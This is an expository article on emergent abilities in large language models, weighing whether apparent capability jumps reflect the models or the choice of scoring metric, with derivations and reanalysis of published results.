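# Emergent abilities and the choice of metric: whether a metric-relative definition is meaningless or only needs careful specification

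## What an emergent ability is, and why the metric came into dispute

An emergent ability is one that small language models lack and large ones have. The term spread after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of cases in which models below a certain size did no better on a test than random guessing, while larger models did far better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that these jumps came mainly from the scoring rules. Scoring the same answers by a different rule can turn a jump into a steady improvement with size. Researchers still disagree about whether this makes the concept meaningless or only requires people who use it to specify the scoring rule.

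### Models, scale and loss

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on a very large body of text. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

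Loss measures how well the training has worked. If the model gives probability *p* to the correct next token, the loss for that token is −log *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Researchers average this loss over text they kept out of the training data.

Scale is the size of the model or of its training. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of parameters (*N*), the number of tokens in the training run (*D*) and the compute (*C*), which is the total number of arithmetic operations. A common approximation is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, because processing one token takes about six operations per parameter. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

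Loss falls as a power law as parameters, data or compute grow, and researchers call the fitted curve a scaling law. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce an early estimate of about 0.076 for the parameter exponent, which means that doubling a model's size lowers its loss by roughly 5 percent. The gain is small, but a developer can forecast it before paying for the training run. According to Wei and colleagues, researchers had found that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

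Few people care about loss for its own sake, though. They want to know whether a model can add, translate or pass an exam. To measure that, an evaluator needs a task, which is a set of problems, and a metric, which is a rule that turns the model's answers into a number.

### One sum, two marks

The same task can be scored with many metrics. Suppose a child adds 4237 and 5487 and writes 2724 instead of 9724. A teacher who accepts only fully correct answers gives no marks, while one who gives a mark for each correct digit gives three out of four. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), uses this sum to show that marking by digit also has a fault, since an answer with only one wrong digit is off by 7,000.

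Language model researchers call the strict rule exact match. It is an all-or-nothing metric, while marking each digit separately is a graded one.

Now suppose the child improves steadily, getting one more digit right in every four-digit sum each term. For the same work, the digit marks rise every term, while the whole-answer marks stay at zero until the last term, when they jump to full marks.

### The definition of 2022

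Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by simply extrapolating from the smaller models. They took the general idea from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, though philosophers had used the word since the nineteenth century.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes how an emergent ability looks on a graph of score against scale. The score stays near the level of random guessing until scale reaches some threshold, then climbs well above it. The paper compares this change to a phase transition in physics, such as the freezing of water.

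Many of their examples came from few-shot prompting, in which an evaluator gives the model a few solved problems followed by a new one, and the model continues the text without further training. Arithmetic is the best-known case. Wei and Tay's 2022 post, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, described GPT-3's scores on multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, followed by a substantial jump. Berti and colleagues cite figures from Ganguli and colleagues (2022) showing that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion.

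The thresholds lay far apart. Wei and colleagues compiled a list from which these entries come (LaMDA and PaLM were Google's models, Gopher was DeepMind's):

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
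| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling which sense of a word a sentence uses (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

As the first row shows, the definition also covered techniques. Wei and colleagues counted a way of prompting or fine-tuning as emergent if it clearly helped large models but did not help small ones.

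"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" treats the thresholds as dependent on the model. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Better training data and differences in design may explain this. So "this ability emerges at 100 billion parameters" is shorthand for a claim about a particular model family, meaning models of one design trained at different scales.

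The same holds for the metric, though less obviously. The one-line definition uses the word "present" without naming a metric. To apply it to few-shot tasks, Wei and colleagues had to specify what counts as present. They called an ability emergent if performance is random up to a certain scale and well above random after it. Random performance is a score, so it depends on a metric. Guessing scores 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, 50 percent on a yes-or-no test and practically nothing on exact match for a long number. A different metric changes both the baseline and how far a given model scores above it.

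The threshold for emergence also depends on how far above the baseline a model must score. A random guess at the sum of two three-digit numbers is right about once in a thousand tries. GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters was right 8 percent of the time, well above chance, and Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit arithmetic in the GPT-3 family at that size. But 8 percent accuracy is too low for practical use, and a reader who sets a higher bar will put the threshold somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

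### What its authors already conceded

Wei and colleagues wrote that exact match may make many small, compounding improvements look like a sudden one when the correct answer is a long string, and that the same may be true of multi-step problems in which only the final answer counts. For six tasks with apparent jumps, they also measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it was already improving among the small models whose ordinary scores had not risen.

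Even so, they judged the metric to be "at best an incomplete explanation", for two reasons. First, a jump in the final answers does not explain why the intermediate steps should also improve suddenly. Second, many of the jumps, including five of the eight few-shot examples they plotted, occurred on classification tasks, where the model chooses among given options. Such a choice involves no long string of tokens in which small errors could accumulate. The loss measurements also did not allow them to predict at what scale a jump would come.

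The later dispute depends on the point about classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that the usual score for multiple-choice questions is also all-or-nothing. A model scores 1 if it gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model raises its probability for the correct option from 5 to 30 percent while a wrong option stands at 35. The model has learned a good deal but still scores 0. On this view, the metric explanation covers classification tasks too, because their scoring rule also discards partial progress.

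### The challenge of 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that, for a given task and a fixed set of model outputs, emergent abilities appear because the researcher has chosen a metric that scores those outputs nonlinearly or discontinuously, not because the models' behaviour changes fundamentally at some scale. Under a linear or continuous metric, they said, the same outputs show smooth, predictable improvement. They supported this with a small mathematical model, tests on GPT-3's arithmetic, an analysis of published results and demonstrations with image-processing networks.

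"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" treats sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergent abilities. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present almost instantaneously as scale grows, and unpredictability means that nobody could have foreseen the scale at which this happens.

The one-line definition of 2022 requires neither abruptness nor unpredictability. A score that rose gradually from 1 percent to 80 percent over many model sizes would satisfy it as well as one that jumped, and its authors present unpredictability only as an inference. Schaeffer and colleagues drew the two properties from the work of Wei, Ganguli and their respective co-authors, a fair reading given the references to thresholds and phase transitions. But this reading limits what their argument can show. If they are right, the increase from 1 to 80 percent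 in three-digit addition was neither abrupt nor unpredictable, but the small model still got nearly every sum wrong and the large one got most of them right.

The discussion section of "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" cautions that the paper does not claim large language models cannot display emergent abilities. It claims that the emergent abilities reported in earlier work "might likely be a mirage". Elsewhere, the paper calls the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and much of the later disagreement depends on which one a reader takes as the paper's conclusion.

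### A dispute that outlived its models

The models in these studies are long out of date. Van Duijn and colleagues list GPT-3 and Gopher among "earlier flagship models" and note that their makers trained them on too little text for their size. Wei and Tay reported as a striking result that a very large model, prompted to reason step by step, solved 57 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Berti and colleagues report a score of 96.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that has since had many successors.

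Berti and colleagues find that there is still no consensus on what "emergent ability" means, and they ask whether an ability that jumps under a binary metric but rises continuously under a finer one should still count as emergent. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all, and that it is an open question which of the remaining transitions reflect a real change inside the model.

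### Three answers

The claim that three-digit addition emerged in the GPT-3 family between 6 and 175 billion parameters could be true under exact match but false under a graded metric. If so, one might say three things about it.

The most dismissive view is that a claim of emergence has no content. If anyone can make emergence appear or disappear by changing the scoring rule, then two people who argue over whether a model's ability to add "really" emerged have nothing to be right or wrong about. They are like two people arguing over whether a town is far away when neither has said from where.

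Another view is that the claim has content but is about the metric, not the model. Exact match turns steady progress into a leap for language models, just as it did for the child with the exercise book, so anyone who reports the leap has learned something about exact match. This is closest to the view of Schaeffer and colleagues, who called emergent abilities possible "creations of the researcher's choices". They openly assume, without arguing for it at length, that a real emergent ability should show up under all reasonable metrics. A critic can reject that assumption, and can also point out that every model was scored with the same metric, so the metric alone cannot explain the difference between 1 percent and 80 percent. The reply would be that nobody disputes the difference, only the shape of the curve between the two scores.

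The remaining answer is that the claim has content once its author names the metric and justifies it. The comparison with the distant town points this way too, because "far away" becomes perfectly meaningful as soon as someone adds "from London". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, contains a definition built on these lines. It calls the usual informal notion of emergence "useful but incomplete" and replaces the bare word "ability" with an average score:

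*A*(*s*) = the average of *m*(*M*ₛ, *x*, *y*) over problems *x* with correct answers *y*.

Here *M*ₛ is the model at scale *s*, and *m* is the metric. The definition includes the sequence of models, the distribution of problems and the metric, so a claim that omits any of them is incomplete, just as "far away" is incomplete without a starting point. Specifying a metric that scores whole answers is easy, but justifying it requires a reason to care about whole answers more than individual digits. Someone paying an invoice has such a reason, while someone forecasting the next model's performance may be better off counting correct digits.

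## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

A child who gets one more digit right each term, but is marked only on whole sums, scores zero until the last term. Schaeffer and colleagues made this idea precise in a short derivation. It starts with a loss that falls smoothly as models grow and ends with a curve that closely resembles the published jumps, although nothing in the language model changes suddenly.

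### From loss to whole answers

Let *N* be the number of parameters, and suppose that the loss per token follows a power law:

loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^*α*

Here *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one, so the loss falls as *N* grows. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and any loss that falls smoothly would also work.

Since the loss on a token is −log *p*, solving for *p* gives the per-token accuracy:

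*p*(*N*) = exp(−loss(*N*)) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*)

As the model grows, the loss approaches 0 and *p* approaches 1.

Now suppose that the evaluator scores an answer of *L* tokens by exact match. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent of one another, the probabilities multiply:

exact match ≈ *p*^*L*

An evaluator who wants to give partial credit can use the token edit distance instead. This is the smallest number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. For an answer of the right length, it is roughly the number of wrong tokens. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so on average:

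wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

(The appendix of the paper has *L*(1 − *ε*) with *ε* as the error rate, a slip for *Lε*.) For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give these values:

| Per-token accuracy *p* | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes one fewer error per answer, and exact match gains 14 percentage points. Raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 removes one more error per answer, but exact match gains 42 points. The second gain is larger because an additional correct token raises the exact-match score only if all the other tokens are correct too.

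### Longer answers need larger models

Putting the formula for *p* into the formula for exact match gives:

exact match ≈ exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)^*α*)

So requiring *L* correct tokens has the same effect as multiplying the loss by *L*. To make up for this, a model needs *L*^(1/|*α*|) times as many parameters, where |*α*| is *α* without its minus sign. With *α* = −0.5, a four-token answer requires 16 times as many parameters as a one-token answer, and a 20-token answer requires 400 times as many.

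This factor is the same at every level of the score. Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of scale, and on such a graph the curve for 20-token answers has exactly the same shape as the curve for single tokens, but lies further to the right. Longer answers do not make it steeper. They change which part of the curve falls within the range of models that somebody has trained, as these values for *α* = −0.5 illustrate:

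| Model size (*N*/*c*) | One token | Five tokens | Twenty tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Four models scored on single tokens fall on the upper part of the curve, where progress is gradual. If a researcher scores 20-token answers instead, the same models fall at the foot of the curve and along its steep part, so the graph looks like an emergent ability. Edit distance shows gradual progress for answers of any length because it changes linearly with *p*.

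Alpay and Alakkad (2026) derive nearly the same factor from a different starting point in their preprint *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. They assume that the probability of error on one part of an answer shrinks at least as fast as *aλ*^(−*α*), where *λ* is scale, *a* is a constant and *α* is now positive. They then consider the scale at which the score passes a fixed threshold. Requiring *k* parts to be correct at once multiplies this scale by about *k*^(1/*α*), which is 16 for *k* = 4 and *α* = 0.5.

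The proof relies on an inequality, so the factor is an upper bound on the delay. If the error follows the power law exactly, the delay for *k* = 4 and *α* = 0.5 is about tenfold at a threshold of 50 percent and fifteenfold at 90 percent, and it approaches sixteenfold as the threshold approaches 100 percent.

Alpay and Alakkad also gave 23 problems to nine models from six laboratories, leaving out the strongest models available. Six of the problems required both the smallest whole-number scale at which a given formula reaches a given threshold and the size of the last step before it. Qwen3 14B solved all six, and the other eight models solved none. Alpay and Alakkad present this as an example of the metric effect and describe the graded score as rising gradually.

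The figures do not support this well. The graded scores reported for the weaker models are 0, 0.5 and 1.0, apparently out of 6, so the graded score also jumps when it reaches 6. The nine models also do not belong to a single family. Gemma 3 27B, which solved none of these problems, has about twice as many parameters as Qwen3 14B, so size does not separate the successful model from the others. Alpay and Alakkad call the test "deliberately small" and do not offer it as evidence for their theorems.

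### How fast the digits have to improve

The derivation assumes that per-token loss falls, and we can estimate how fast it fell for GPT-3's arithmetic from the model's scores on three-digit addition, which were 1, 8 and 80 percent at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer has three digits, each digit is one token, and errors are independent, then the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the accuracy per sum, or about 22, 43 and 93 percent.

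This progression is much gentler than 1, 8 and 80, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, but the improvement is still very large. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the loss per digit would have fallen by more than 90 percent, from about 0.84 to 0.07. Under a scaling law with the early exponent of 0.076, the average loss on ordinary text would fall by only 18 percent over the same range.

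So the formula *p*^*L* and the slow decline in average loss are not enough to explain GPT-3's rise in arithmetic accuracy. The model's accuracy on individual digits must have improved much faster than its prediction of text in general. Exact-match scoring explains why accuracy on whole answers lagged behind accuracy on individual digits, but not why the latter improved so much.

### Errors that come together

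Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but say that the approximation still reproduces the published curves qualitatively. Their appendix simplifies further by giving every token the same chance of error, ignoring answers that are too long or too short, and at one point swapping the order of an average and a logarithm, a step they acknowledge most mathematicians would object to.

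Dependence between errors can greatly change the exact match score. Suppose a model gets either every token of a five-token answer right or every token wrong. If it is right 70 percent of the time, its per-token accuracy and exact match score are both 0.7, whereas the formula for independent errors gives an exact match score of 0.17. If instead no answer contains more than one error, exact match falls below the formula's value. With *p* = 0.9, it would be 0.5 instead of 0.59.

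The expected number of wrong tokens is the sum of each token's chance of being wrong, whether or not the errors are related. Two models can therefore have the same average edit distance while one gets four times as many sums fully correct, a difference that shows up in exact match. Average edit distance is smoother than exact match partly because it leaves out how the errors are distributed among the answers.

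### Thresholds and multiple choice

The simplest way to create a jump is to put a pass mark on a smooth score. Alpay and Alakkad give the example of a confidence of 1 − 1/*λ* at scale *λ*, with a pass mark of 0.9. The confidence is 0.889 at *λ* = 9, which fails, and 0.9 at *λ* = 10, which passes. The reported result goes from 0 to 1 while the confidence rises by about one percentage point. Alpay and Alakkad prove that this can happen however small the steps in the underlying score are.

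Exact match is discontinuous only on a single answer, which is either right or wrong. Averaged over many problems, it follows *p*^*L*, which is steep but continuous. For five tokens, raising *p* by 0.01 never adds more than five percentage points to the score.

A multiple-choice score likewise jumps on each question when the correct option overtakes the strongest wrong one. But the published score is an average over many questions, so it can rise gradually. If a test has 900 questions whose crossing points are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size adds 300 correct answers, and the average rises in a straight line on that scale. The average jumps only if a large share of the questions cross within a narrow range of model sizes.

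The derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues uses the same *p* for every question, so all the questions become answerable at the same scale. Real questions differ in difficulty and in how tempting their wrong options are. These differences are also why the probability of the correct option alone forecasts accuracy poorly. The all-or-nothing rule is therefore only part of the explanation when a real multiple-choice score jumps. The questions must also have become answerable at about the same scale, which depends on the task and the models.

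### Small tests and missing models

Even a score that rises smoothly can look flat if the test has too few problems. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.25 gets a whole five-digit answer right about once in a thousand attempts, which is about a hundred times better than picking five digits at random. On a test of 100 problems, it still has a 91 percent chance of scoring zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a lack of resolution. A test of 100 problems can show accuracy only in steps of one percentage point, which is too coarse to distinguish an accuracy of one in a thousand from zero. The evaluator would need about 3,000 problems to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Token-level scoring needs far less data, because the same 100 answers contain 500 tokens and the model would get about 125 of them right.

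A shortage of models has a similar effect. Developers usually train only a few sizes in each family, with large gaps between them. If a 7-billion-parameter model scores near zero and the next one, with 175 billion, scores 80 percent, performance appears to jump, but nobody has observed what happens between those sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the metric, too little test data and too few large models can "fully" explain sharp and unpredictable changes, and they tested this explanation against actual results.

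### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

The most direct experiments used the GPT-3 family, because outsiders could query it through OpenAI's programming interface. In March 2023 four sizes were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had each model multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They predicted from the mathematics that a graded metric would remove the jump, that a larger test set would reveal nonzero accuracy in the small models, and that longer answers would lower the scores predictably.

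Under exact match, accuracy showed the familiar jump when the target was four or five digits long. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. Target length also had roughly the predicted effect. Exact-match accuracy fell by about the same factor for each additional digit, while edit distance grew approximately in proportion to length.

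To test the effect of resolution, they kept exact match as the metric and generated more problems. All four models now scored above chance on both tasks. Defenders of emergence will find this result harder to dismiss than the rescoring, because the metric stayed the same. If an emergent ability is one that small models lack entirely, this ability does not qualify, because the small GPT-3 models had it to some degree.

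However, the graphs for this experiment plot accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent takes up as much room as a rise from 10 to 100 percent. Improvement by a constant factor looks like a straight line there. On an ordinary axis, the same scores would still lie close to zero and then climb steeply. The additional data showed that the small models had some ability to do the sums, but did not make the exact-match curve any less steep.

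Four models are also a small sample for judging whether improvement is smooth. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and neither metric would reveal a sudden change between those two sizes. The edit-distance results are consistent with steady improvement, but they cannot establish it for untested sizes.

### Counting metrics on BIG-Bench

Most other model families with reported jumps were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Each task has a preferred metric, with 39 metrics in all. They reasoned that if metrics create emergence, it should be concentrated under a few of them.

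They first applied an automatic emergence score, which is high when the overall gain is large relative to the typical step between model sizes. They found possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. Because a high score is only suggestive, they also used the list that Wei compiled by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. According to The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, 67 of the 137 abilities come from BIG-Bench. The hand-labelled cases appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92 percent of the cases appeared under two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

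The meaning of the 92 percent figure depends on what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all tasks do, nearly all emergent tasks will too, even if the metric has no influence on emergence.

Two papers that filtered BIG-Bench for other purposes provide estimates. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) started with 212 tasks and removed those with an unsuitable format, several subtasks, fewer than 150 examples or no human baseline. Of the 67 that remained, 57 (85 percent) used multiple choice or exact match. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues counted experiment records, each of which is one model's score on one task in one set-up. After some initial filtering, 93 percent of the records had one of three preferred metrics: multiple choice, exact match or ROUGE-L-Sum, a measure of text overlap.

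The 92 percent figure is only slightly above the base rate of 85 percent. Wei's list contains 67 BIG-Bench abilities. At the base rate, about 57 of them would appear under one of the two metrics, compared with about 62 at 92 percent, and chance could account for a difference of five. The comparison is rough, because the filters may have favoured tasks with common metrics and because Schaeffer and colleagues counted combinations of task, metric and model family. Still, emergent abilities are concentrated under these two metrics mostly because the metrics are so widely used.

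The same goes for the 35 metrics under which the hand-made list contains no emergent abilities. If three metrics cover 93 percent of the records, the other 36 share the remaining 7 percent. Some of these, such as "gender_bias_score", belong to a few specialised tasks. Emergent abilities had few opportunities to appear under these metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that emergence claims may suffer from multiple comparisons, because if researchers examine enough curves, some will jump by chance. They estimate that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and they put the total at about 10⁶ combinations. The product of these numbers is actually about 9 × 10⁴, less than a tenth of their total. Even that is probably too high, because the whole benchmark has only 39 preferred metrics and each task uses only some of them. The warning is reasonable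 for a small bump on a short test, but it does not apply to a rise from 1 to 80 percent on a task as well studied as GPT-3's addition.

### Partial credit that is still steep

Scoring the same task in several ways is a better test than counting metrics. Wei and colleagues had done this for three BIG-Bench tasks in which the model writes its answer freely. The jump appeared under every metric the benchmark offered for those tasks, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which all give credit for partial matches. They concluded that exact-match scoring did not fully explain the jump.

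Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken this conclusion, because they show that a metric can give partial credit and still penalize errors steeply. BLEU, a machine translation metric, compares the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in an answer with those in a reference text. It takes the geometric mean of the four match rates, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. The three-word answer "hello there general" scores 0 even when the reference is identical, because it contains no four-word sequence.

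ROUGE-L-Sum finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. When there are several references, it combines the matches. This disproportionately favors models that make few errors, since a match with one reference can include words missing from a match with another. In the simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum dropped sharply when the per-token error rate rose slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.1.

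So a jump under BLEU or ROUGE does not show that the ability itself appeared suddenly. But the simulations do not cover BLEURT, and they use artificial errors rather than the three tasks that Wei and colleagues examined. The results on those tasks may have the same explanation, but the simulations do not show that they do.

### LaMDA and the Brier score

BIG-Bench had published LaMDA's outputs, but not those of the other closed model families. Schaeffer and colleagues selected tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

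*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that this test covered only four tasks, and argues that a better Brier score need not mean better choices. The score also depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives 0.1 to the correct one and 0.9 to a single wrong one. Its Brier score is 0.405. If a larger model still gives 0.1 to the correct option but spreads the rest evenly over the three wrong ones, the score improves to 0.27, even though the larger model is no more likely to choose the right answer.

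Two of the four tasks have only two options, so there is one wrong option and nothing to divide. A similar problem still arises. A small model that picks an option at random and always gives it a probability of 0.9 is right half the time and has an average Brier score of 0.41. A larger model that is no better at identifying the right option, but gives each a probability of 0.5, scores 0.25. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly over a series of models just because they become less overconfident.

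The Brier score rewards a model for losing false confidence, which is a real improvement but a different one from learning to pick the right answer. It therefore matters whether the scores are better or worse than guessing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* gives the Brier scores for even guessing on the four tasks as 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and concludes that the results still support emergence. Smooth improvement towards these values could reflect better calibration alone, but getting below them requires some knowledge of the answers.

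### Jumps made on purpose

In their final set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image-processing networks. They chose these networks because, as far as they knew, nobody had observed abrupt transitions in them. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* attributes the lack of earlier observations to computer vision researchers not using the harsh metrics that are common in language research.

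One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then defined a new metric, the share of test images whose squared error was below a cutoff. With cutoffs of 0.003 and 0.004, the networks appeared to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images.

The other experiments required several correct answers at once. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, and their accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size. When they received credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly, their scores jumped. Older convolutional networks gave a similar result on handwritten digits, especially when the graph included only a few network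 sizes.

These experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump, because the networks, images and training were the same in both graphs and only the scoring differed. The experiments leave open whether a metric produced the jumps in language models. Gradual and sudden improvement can both lead to a steep exact-match curve, so which one occurred cannot be determined from the curve alone.

The metrics also have different origins. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the autoencoder cutoffs because they produced the effect, and the paper gives no practical reason to care whether an image's error is below 0.003. By contrast, people scored sums by exact match long before anyone was looking for emergence.

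The phrase "likely wholly responsible" comes from the May 2023 preprint. In the NeurIPS version later that year, Schaeffer and colleagues call the choice of metric only "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They also discuss a rival account by Caballero and colleagues, in which the power law itself has one or more breaks, and grant that each explanation could be true of different abilities. If per-token accuracy has such a break, exact match may exaggerate it, but a graded metric should also show it.

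## Jumps that remain when partial credit is given

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found a possible jump in their own data under metrics that give partial credit, and later studies have found other such jumps.

### A kink in the loss

The break shows up in the six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's loss was already falling before its ordinary scores rose. In three of these tasks, the model writes out its answer: modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, and transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet. Up to about 27 billion parameters, LaMDA got almost everything wrong on all three. The loss started falling faster at the size where the scores began to rise sharply.

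Wei replied to critics with two of these graphs in his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. For the arithmetic task, he found that the loss was only slightly smoother than the ordinary score. For phonetic transliteration, he pointed to a large kink that breaks the earlier trend and would have been hard to predict.

Answer length cannot explain such a kink. An answer's total loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so a longer answer scales the curve vertically without adding a kink.

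The choice of horizontal axis might explain the sharp drop in transliteration loss, however. If a loss falls by 0.02 for every additional billion parameters, it drops by 0.02 between 1 and 2 billion parameters and by 1.28 between 64 and 128 billion. These two steps have the same width on a logarithmic axis, so a linear decline looks flat at first and then steep. Wei answers this objection for the arithmetic scores, which still rise steeply between 7 and 13 billion parameters on a linear axis, but he does not replot the transliteration loss. He also defends the logarithmic axis by arguing that developers increase model size by multiplication, with each LaMDA model roughly twice the size of the one before.

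Even if the kink is real, it is a change of slope in a loss that was already falling, on one task and in one model family. Wei also cites tasks that jump under several partial-credit metrics at once, but these are weaker evidence because BLEU and ROUGE can fall steeply when a model makes a few more errors.

The other three of the six tasks were multiple choice. On these, the loss fell for both the correct and the incorrect options as LaMDA grew. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models assigning less extreme probabilities. A less overconfident model can have a lower loss on both kinds of option, just as it can have a better Brier score, without picking the correct one more often.

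So the early improvement on these tasks may not have been progress towards the right answers. The two losses separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose substantially as they did. The gap between them is a graded measure of how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.

### A threshold in the training loss

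Researchers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University ran a larger test for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained their own models so they could keep the training text, tokenizer and design the same. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

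When scores were plotted against training loss instead of model size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of the 12 test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (an English examination covering 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 0.11. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four sets.

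For MMLU and C-Eval, the team replaced accuracy with two graded metrics. The probability of the correct option also began to improve only at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score was falling before that, but it had not dropped below 0.75, the score for even guessing among four options. (This version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors instead of averaging them, so the baseline is four times the earlier 0.1875.) On the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored, the team found that only the largest model did better than even guessing.

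This is better evidence than the transliteration task, because it comes from many models and checkpoints and the graded metrics have clear baselines. But it covers only two of the four sets. The team scored GSM8K solely by whether the final answer was right after several written steps of reasoning, and under that rule small improvements in accuracy at each step can produce a late rise. On all four sets the scores also climbed gradually after the threshold, so the graphs show a change in slope rather than a sudden jump.

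### A new definition on a new axis

On the strength of these results, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* redefines an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with a higher training loss and present in models with a lower one. If the score is rescaled so that guessing counts as 0, the definition takes this form:

score = *f*(loss) if loss < *η*, and 0 otherwise

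Here *η* is the threshold, and *f* is any function that rises as the loss falls. For models trained on the same number of tokens, a scaling law connects loss to the number of parameters *N*:

loss(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*

*L*∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, *N*₀ is a constant, and *α* is positive this time. Setting the loss equal to *η* gives the size at which the ability appears:

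*N* = *N*₀(*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*)

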